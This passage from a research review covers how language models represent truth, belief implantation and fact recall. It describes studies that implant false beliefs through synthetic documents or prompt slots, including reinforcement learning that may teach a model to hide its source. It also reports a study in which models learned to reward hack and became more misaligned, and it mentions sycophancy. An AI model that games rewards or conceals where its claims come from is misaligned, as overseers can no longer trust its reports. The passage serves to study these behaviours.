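| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases, because uncertainty after false statements keeps growing when memorisation has slowed. But all three measures rise together for most of training, without the abrupt change seen in the small network. The researchers suggest this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also reports a gradual change in a newer family of models. The error of a truth probe on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and to 0.111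 in the released base model. The error may have fallen because a truth signal formed slowly or because the model learned more facts.

The mechanism does not seem to carry over to large models. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation, which builds up gradually over many layers. They present the small network's mechanism as one way a truth signal could arise and expect large models to use others. The general claim that a model can lower its loss by inferring whether a text is reliable does not depend on this circuit.

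### Truthful and untruthful kinds of author

A model could also infer reliability from who seems to be writing. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to represent these sources as one type of author, or persona. It can then infer from the context which type is writing and continue accordingly. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their own hypothesis as a simple way to quantify this idea. Their four-token sequences contain no stylistic clues, so the network has to rely on the facts alone.

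Joshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alpaca, an early chat model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations for the question alone, whether its answer would be truthful. The predictions were better than guessing but far from reliable, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%. The researchers then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. On other, factually unrelated questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement.

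Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may partly reflect the wording of the answers, since "no" is often correct in TruthfulQA. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, so the tendency to give false answers carried over more clearly than the tendency to give true ones.

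Their experiment with artificial data is easier to interpret. They trained small transformers on equations from invented authors, each identified by a name token. Every operation had a true and a false meaning, so applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one version, some authors were mostly right about every operation and others mostly wrong. The model then predicted that an author who had been right about three operations would also be right about a fourth that it had never seen that author use. In another version, the main authors were each right about different operations. The model then predicted that the author who had been right about three operations would be wrong about the fourth, because the most similar author was wrong about it.

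Activations in the first version contained both the true and the false answer, whichever kind of author came first in the prompt. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author. If large models work the same way, training a model to be truthful may mostly change which answer it outputs.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a similar dependence on role inside Gemma 3 27B. They inserted a prewritten conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Before the conversation, a probe classified factual answers about chakras as factual. Afterwards it classified them as non-factual, but its classification of answers to basic science questions mostly stayed the same. The change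 was much weaker after science fiction stories, and the researchers attribute the change to role-play rather than to a difference in what the model knows. The result fits better with a representation of an author who is wrong about some subjects and right about others than with a single signal for "this text is unreliable", like the one in the small network, because a single signal would not explain why the basic science answers were mostly unaffected.

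### When most of the text is wrong

Ravfogel and colleagues say explicitly that "true" in the four-token sequences means only that an attribute is the most frequent one for its subject. The mechanism compares the input with what the network memorised, which was whatever was common in training. If 70 of 100 training documents named Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would produce the cancellation, while "Canberra" would leave the longer vector and make the network less confident about the next fact, as a random error does.

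Their experiments could not reveal this problem, because the false attributes were random and no single one could appear more often than the correct one. But many real falsehoods are repeated in the same form, like the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments.

Grouping authors can sometimes help a model give the right answer when most writers are wrong. Suppose the few writers who name Canberra are also right about other subjects, where most writers agree with them. A model could learn to treat them as one type of author and give their answer in a reliable context. But the model would be relying on whatever those writers have in common, and Joshi and colleagues do not know which features real models use. It could just as easily group writers who share a formal style and the same mistake.

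## False facts placed in the prompt or in the training data

A model's context can contradict what the model learned in training. Longpre and co-authors (2021) and Xie and co-authors (2023) studied such conflicts by placing a contradicting claim before a question and measuring how often the model kept its original answer, which is called the memorisation ratio. A single ratio for a whole model cannot show whether answers change more easily on some subjects than on others.

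### How far a context moves an answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, expected context to matter less for subjects that are common in the training text. If a prompt begins "Harry hugged Voldemort" and then asks how friendly the two are, what the model learned about their rivalry should limit the effect of the new sentence. "Susie hugged Alia" should have a larger effect, because the model has little other information about that pair.

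They defined two scores. Let p(a | c, q) be the probability of answer a to question q after context c, and let p(a | q) be the average of that probability over all contexts. The persuasion score of a context is

persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

It is 0 if the context leaves every answer at its average probability, and it grows as the probabilities move away from that average. The susceptibility of a question is its average persuasion score, weighted by how likely each context is:

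susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) persuasion(c, q)

As an invented example, suppose there are two equally likely contexts and two possible answers. For an unfamiliar country, the first answer has a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in the other, so the average is 0.5. Each context then has a persuasion score of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and the susceptibility is also 0.37. For a familiar country, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and the susceptibility is only 0.01. Neither score depends on which answer is true, so a context that supports a right answer can be as persuasive as one that supports a wrong one.

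Du and colleagues used 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's official language is. For each kind, they took 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and built 600 contexts from templates like "The capital of {entity} is {answer}". They ran these through six Pythia models of different sizes.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of question in open form, and for 61 in yes-or-no form. The difference tended to grow with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The pattern was clearer among the highest scores, which were seldom found in questions about very common pairs. Scores for rare pairs ranged from very low to very high.

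Familiarity therefore makes an answer somewhat harder for the context to change, at least in these fairly small base models. The context's relevance had a more consistent effect. In every model, contexts that mentioned the entity were more persuasive than those that didn't for at least 95% of the open questions. Adding "Definitely" to the claim made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions, perhaps because the word makes "Yes" a more likely continuation whatever the claim is.

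These scores measure how much the answers change, but we cannot use them to determine whether a model treats a claim from its context as true or merely continues the text in line with it, as it would continue a novel.

### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Training can change a model's stored knowledge. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Rowan Wang and co-authors introduced in 2025, trains a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with stating the claim in the prompt.

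For each claim, the researchers started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including supporting background and consequences. A language model then generated types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each with a marker at the start, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. A model trained without the web pages and the marker tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

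The 24 false claims fell into four groups:

- events after the end of the model's training text, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

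For comparison, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) to make each claim as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. They also tried AlphaEdit, a method that directly rewrites selected parameters.

They then measured what they call belief depth with three kinds of test. One kind checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. For example, a model trained to treat 450 °F as the usual temperature for baking cakes, instead of 350 °F, had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Prompting and document training both did well, except on some egregious claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. Success on claims about the most recent events is weaker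 evidence, because the original model's answers often fitted those claims too. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so it seemed more plausible that they had never happened.

In one test, the researchers challenged the model with an instruction that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told it to answer from common sense. This greatly reduced agreement with the false claim after prompting but only slightly after document training. The results were similar when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The document-trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In one case, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 noted that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

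The gap is partly to be expected, because the two methods put the claim in different places. A prompted model still has the right answer in its parameters, and a challenge just adds newer context. Document training changes the parameters, so the model has less to fall back on.

In a third kind of test, Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the model's activations for the false claims and the true versions. After either prompting or document training, the probes tended to classify the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious claims. An ordinary truth probe is therefore not enough to tell whether a model was trained on a claim or only given it in the prompt.

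In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new probes to separate true from false across these and 20 other subjects, leaving out one subject at a time for testing. Including implanted true facts made the probes less likely to merely detect synthetic training. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods. When the facts had been implanted by training on documents, the probes missed all the claims about events later than the training text and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false claim does not necessarily show that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style.

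### Where the tests of belief depth fall short

A model could pass one test and fail another on the same claim. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, Llama used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the error in a text. This result fits the argument in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* that language models have belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check, which makes the measures of belief the main weakness of this research.

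An implanted claim may also fail to guide what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting faults in a test, as acceptable. The model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding tasks where it learned to reward hack. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If it had linked reward hacking with acceptable conduct, the coding training should not have made it behave badly elsewhere. Putting the same idea in the prompt during that training largely prevented the misalignment.

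Documents did steer later learning when they linked reward hacking to ethical stances that the model had not previously associated with it. They therefore seem to fail to steer learning when their claims must override an existing association. The tests of belief depth did not reveal this difference.

### Naming the prompt as the source

When an ordinary model goes along with a falsehood in its prompt, its answer usually cites the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that Qwen3-8B did this almost every time, with phrases such as "the provided facts state". They tried to train a model to instead treat any claim in a marked slot of its system prompt as its own knowledge.

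Training examples put a false fact in the slot, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to predict text from a world where the fact was true. Sutradhar and Roger also put true facts in the slot in some examples, so that appearing there would not mark a fact as false, and they included ordinary requests with an empty slot or an irrelevant fact.

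They then tested facts that had not appeared in training. An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and neither the answer nor the reasoning before it cited the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In one example, the slot stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28 without mentioning the prompt.

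The same program had generated both the training and test facts, which may have made the task easier. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to 0.6 after 4,000. (The paper's appendix gives a rate of about 0.54 for its own test facts after 100 training facts, lower than the 0.65 in the main text.) The result also did not carry over well to a larger model. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it had mostly learned to follow the slot.

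Citing a source also doesn't imply disbelief, since someone can say they learned of an event from a newspaper and still believe it happened. The trained 8-billion-parameter model cited the prompt more often for events that took place after its training text ended. The training text didn't cover those events, so citing the prompt as the source was accurate.

### Words for falsehood in the activations

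Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of falsehood inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at a middle layer affect the final output and uses that estimate to convert the activations into a ranked list of words. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

Just after the slot, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The model trained to accept facts from the slot averaged 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one, so the difference almost disappeared. Models trained on documents about a single false fact averaged 0.006 for that fact but still averaged 0.324 for other false facts.

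The low reading in the slot-trained model could also mean that it had stopped checking claims in the system prompt, which is different from accepting them as true. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the system prompt but outside the slot, the original model averaged 1.74 falsity words, and the slot-trained models only 0.31 to 0.34. Training had weakened the signal for system prompts in general.

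The model also remained susceptible to pressure. A simulated user first asked whether it was sure, then insisted that authoritative references contradicted it. The original model kept asserting the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the slot-trained model in 47%. Models trained on a single fact did so more often. In the slot-trained model, the number of falsity words did not predict which facts it would abandon (correlation 0.03). However, abandoning a claim is weak evidence of disbelief, because it may only be sycophancy.

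Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. The share of facts that survived both challenges rose to 55%. But they acknowledge that this reward may have only taught the model to hide its source.

Training on false documents can also affect how models judge claims the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.008 probability of being real, compared with 0.116 for the slot-trained model and 0.343 for models trained on a single false fact. All the models still recognised real things, and they rarely mistook famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts for real.

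*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training can narrow the gap between a model's probe scores for well-known truths and well-known falsehoods. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a story about a new dwarf planet lowered the average score for true statements such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" from 0.90 to 0.76, while scores for falsehoods hardly changed. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the same training left scores for true statements near 0.95 and raised those for false ones from 0.08 to 0.17.

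### Playing a character who believes it

A prompt can also lead a model to state a falsehood without presenting it as true. A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, as people believed in his time. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested 15 such roles, ten historical people and five typical figures from past eras. With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time, but its truth representation changed little.

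The researchers also trained the model in several ways. Simple fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Character training was a longer process. It began with a written account of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model towards answers that fitted this account, and then used the model's descriptions of itself in the role. For comparison, the researchers included emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

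The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The change in probe score is on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. To test resistance, the researchers put the false claim in the model's previous turn and then replied that many experts disagreed.

| Training | Change in probe score | Claims defended | Later answers that relied on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
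| Simple fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Simple fine-tuning changed how the model spoke far more than how it represented the claims. Character training made the model defend claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe score less than half as much. How often a model defends a claim when challenged is therefore a poor guide to how much the internal signal has changed. The comparison is rough because the probe score for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, not from outdated science.

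The roles did affect the probe's scores somewhat. When the model was in character, scores fell less for falsehoods that the character would have believed than for other falsehoods on the same topics. This held for all 15 characters, under both prompting and simple fine-tuning. But even after fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the character would have believed averaged 0.43, well below the 0.86 for truths that the character would also have accepted.

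This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a prompt can reverse a truth probe's classifications. Their prompts gave reasons to think that a claim was true, whereas a prompt about Darwin gives no evidence for the aether, only a reason to speak as someone who believed in it. This difference may explain the results, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of prompt on the same claims. The boundary between them isn't fixed, because in the conversation about chakras that Lampinen and colleagues studied, a probe's classifications on that subject reversed as the model went along with the role.

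### Search results as context

Web search helps only if the model's answer matches the retrieved pages. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looked up the source, read its full text where possible and checked whether it supported the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not contain what the model attributed to it. For programming, the judge counted whole answers that used nonexistent packages or functions. The table shows the hallucination rate with and without search.

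| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered it by over a quarter for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus slightly worse on programming. These percentages overstate how often the models were wrong about the world, because they measure support, and a true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination. The judge was fairly reliable. On a sample of research answers, it matched the human verdict on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with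 each other 92.5% of the time.

Most of the errors that remained with search were about what a source contained. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2, but much more for Opus, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may then have the right title in its context but not the passage it needs, and fill in the details itself.

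A model's own mistakes also become part of its context. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over successive turns in tasks that required citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower. All the tested models date from 2025, and newer versions did better within the same family. Without reasoning or search, the average hallucination rate was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, so current models may well have lower rates.

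Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to see when they abstain. Some questions were about invented artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on invented items and tended to guess on obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item has left some traces in the training text, enough that a guess might be right, while an invented one has left no consistent traces.

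## Why models answer better about famous subjects than obscure ones

Work from 2026 suggests that the largest models have stored many facts about obscure subjects but often cannot produce them when asked. For several years before that, researchers mostly took errors about obscure subjects to mean that a model had never stored the fact, because few documents mentioned it.

### Counting the documents that mention both names

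In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text with an entity linker, a program that finds names and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" counted as the same person.

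The count only roughly measures how often the text states the answer. In a sample of 300 questions, each paired with one of its documents, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The rest only mentioned both names.

Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Results were similar for other models and another set of questions. Counting only the documents that mention Dante, or only those that mention Florence, also predicted accuracy overall. But among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, these counts did not predict accuracy. Fame therefore seems to matter mainly because famous names appear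 alongside many others.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder by looking at people who answered questions with the relevant text in front of them. These people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, which were the ones models answered least accurately.

The researchers also tested whether the documents cause the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public collection of web text. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document that mentioned both names for any of these questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents. On questions with few documents, both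 models did badly, so the second had little accuracy to lose. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse in general, which seems too little to explain the large drop.

Accuracy improved only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times its actual size, to match human accuracy. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example.) The estimate assumes later models would learn rare facts no more efficiently than BLOOM did.

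### Popularity as a substitute for counts

Many developers do not publish their training text, so other researchers used a subject's popularity to estimate how often it appears there. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. It has about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for a version of GPT-3. Larger models were more accurate mostly on popular subjects, while providing retrieved Wikipedia passages helped most with obscure ones.

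The PopQA results also show that models can answer correctly without having stored the fact. Accuracy on questions about which country something was in was high for both famous and obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues think models often guessed the country from the name.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) let models answer "unsure". They sorted the subjects in several databases by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. For the film site IMDb, where votes measured popularity, the "head" group contains 767 titles, the "torso" group 4,113 and the "tail" group about 7.5 million. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer GPT-4 gave across all subjects.

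| Group | Correct | Wrong | "Unsure" or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 |
| Torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 |
| Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 |

GPT-4 abstained much more often on obscure subjects than on famous ones, so it gave fewer wrong answers about the obscure ones. But when it did answer, it was wrong 46% of the time on obscure subjects and 37% on famous ones, so abstaining only partly made up for what it did not know. Llama 2 70B did not compensate in this way, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 30.3% on famous subjects to 38.6% on obscure ones.

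### Tracing mentions through training

Page views measure what people read, which may differ from what a model was trained on. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and recorded which subjects each passage mentions. Searching for names would not be enough, because in an article about the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo" may mean a team or a city, and "the team" refers to the Buffalo Bills without naming them. The researchers therefore combined Wikipedia's own links, an entity linker and a program that matches pronouns and descriptions to names. They could then look up every training step that included a passage about a given subject.

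The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. Larger models learned more of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts. This fits the PopQA results, though all these models are small.

As training went on, the 1-billion-parameter model both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. Wording may matter as well as frequency. Among the most frequent pairs, correctly answered questions had a higher share of training steps that gave both names outright, rather than using a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president". Frequent facts were also harder to override with a false statement in the prompt, consistent with the results from Du and colleagues.

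### Storing a fact and producing it

All these studies measured whether a model gave the right answer. A wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the fact during training, or that it stored the fact but the question did not bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

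One of the facts, taken from Wikipedia, is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers use two prompts that imitate the source article. In the first, the model must continue the article's opening, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. The second contains nearly the same passage but ends by asking for the bassist's name. The model must answer both without reasoning first.

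To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers ask it four questions without showing it the passage. In two of them, they ask who the bassist was, using different words each time. In the other two, they reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The model answers the questions both with and without reasoning first.

Each model responds to each prompt eight times, and another model grades the responses. If c responses are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for prompt q is

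g(q) = c / (c + i)

Vague answers and refusals don't count either way. The two definitions are then

- encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage prompts
- known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions

These tests sort facts into five profiles. The table uses invented counts of correct responses to show how the fact about Paterson could fit each profile. A prompt passes if at least five of its eight responses are correct.

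| Profile | Better passage prompt | Worst question, no reasoning | Worst question, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Recall with reasoning | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Recall failure | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Inference without encoding | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Encoding failure | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A model with the "recall failure" profile can complete the article but cannot reliably answer all four questions, even after reasoning. A model with the "inference without encoding" profile may have worked out or guessed the answer, or the passage prompts may have failed to elicit a fact it had stored.

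The next table gives the results for six of the models, as percentages of facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
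| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The smallest model had not encoded most of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all of them, so most of their remaining errors were failures of recall. All 13 models date from 2025, and current models may well recall more.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages with those from the least-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying these rates gives direct recall of about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. If the model had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, its direct recall of rare facts would rise only to 63%, so by this measure recall accounts for nearly all of the difference.

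The difference in encoding was much larger for Gemma 3 4B. The older explanation, that models fail to store obscure facts, may therefore have been largely right for the models of 2022.

### Questions that reverse the order of the text

Models often recall a fact in the order the training text gave it but fail when a question reverses that order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", along with many paraphrases, and then asked who directed the work. The largest model never gave the right name, which was no more probable than a random one from the training statements. When other training statements put the description before the name, the model answered the same kind of question correctly 96.7% of the time.

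The effect also seems to occur with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities on a list, but when asked about those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. The reversed question also starts from the more obscure person, so both frequency and order make it harder.

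The training method may explain this. As a model reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of", it learns to predict the description from the name. It gets no practice predicting the name from the description, because the description comes later in the sentence. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this under simplifying assumptions. In its analysis, one block of a network's parameters links names to descriptions and another links descriptions to names. Training only on sentences that put the name first leaves the second block at zero, so when the model is given a description, the right name scores no higher than a wrong one.

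Models seem able to handle inverse relations themselves. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can reverse a statement that is in its prompt. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on facts stated in both orders answered forward and reversed questions almost equally well. But these models may store each fact twice. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that, in models trained in ways that let them answer in both directions, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart.

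### Recognising an answer without producing it

Calderon and colleagues also found that models could recognise answers that they could not produce. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the questions followed the order of the source, but 74% when they were reversed. When models chose from four answers instead, reversed questions were easier than those in the source's order for 9 of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other 4. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

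An earlier experiment suggests a simpler explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on statements about invented people, then gave them a description and asked for the name. The table shows the range of scores across the six models. On questions with four options, guessing would score 25%. On questions without options, the score measures how much of the right answer's wording appeared in the response.

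| Order in the training statements | Without options | With four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The second row is surprising because the models could produce the right name from a description but did little better than guessing when given four names that included it.

To find out why, Lin, Fu and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing. The models usually began with one of the names in the question, even when they had learned the facts with the description first. This suggests that a model starts from the names in the options, recalls what it knows about them and compares that with the description. Recall tends to fail if the model learned the description first, because it then has to reverse the order of the training text. In one example, a model had learned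 that the composer of the first underwater symphony was Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton.

A model can therefore recognise the answer to a reversed question without having stored the reverse link. The multiple-choice results from Calderon and colleagues are good evidence that the models had stored the facts, but weaker evidence that they had learned the association in both directions.

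### Why reasoning helps recall

A model that reasons before answering can come up with its own candidate answers, which may be why reasoning helps with reversed questions. Reasoning narrowed GPT-5's disadvantage on these questions from 9 points to 2. It also raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts, compared with 11.3 points for popular ones. Overall, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded.

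Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question, such as who plays bass in a band, leaves nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was right. The advantage of reasoning often grew as they drew more answers, and in one case reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer. So reasoning also brings out answers that a model would seldom reach without it, even over many attempts.

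One explanation is that extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a simpler set. Writing the phrase once helped less. On the difficult set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

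The content of the reasoning also matters. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer to the question, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model again named Birendra, but when given meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, the extracted facts helped more than filler did. Related facts seem to make a stored answer easier to reach, much as the source passage does in the encoding test. However, the remaining facts could still include the right name, which may explain part of the improvement.

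False facts in a model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the simpler questions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

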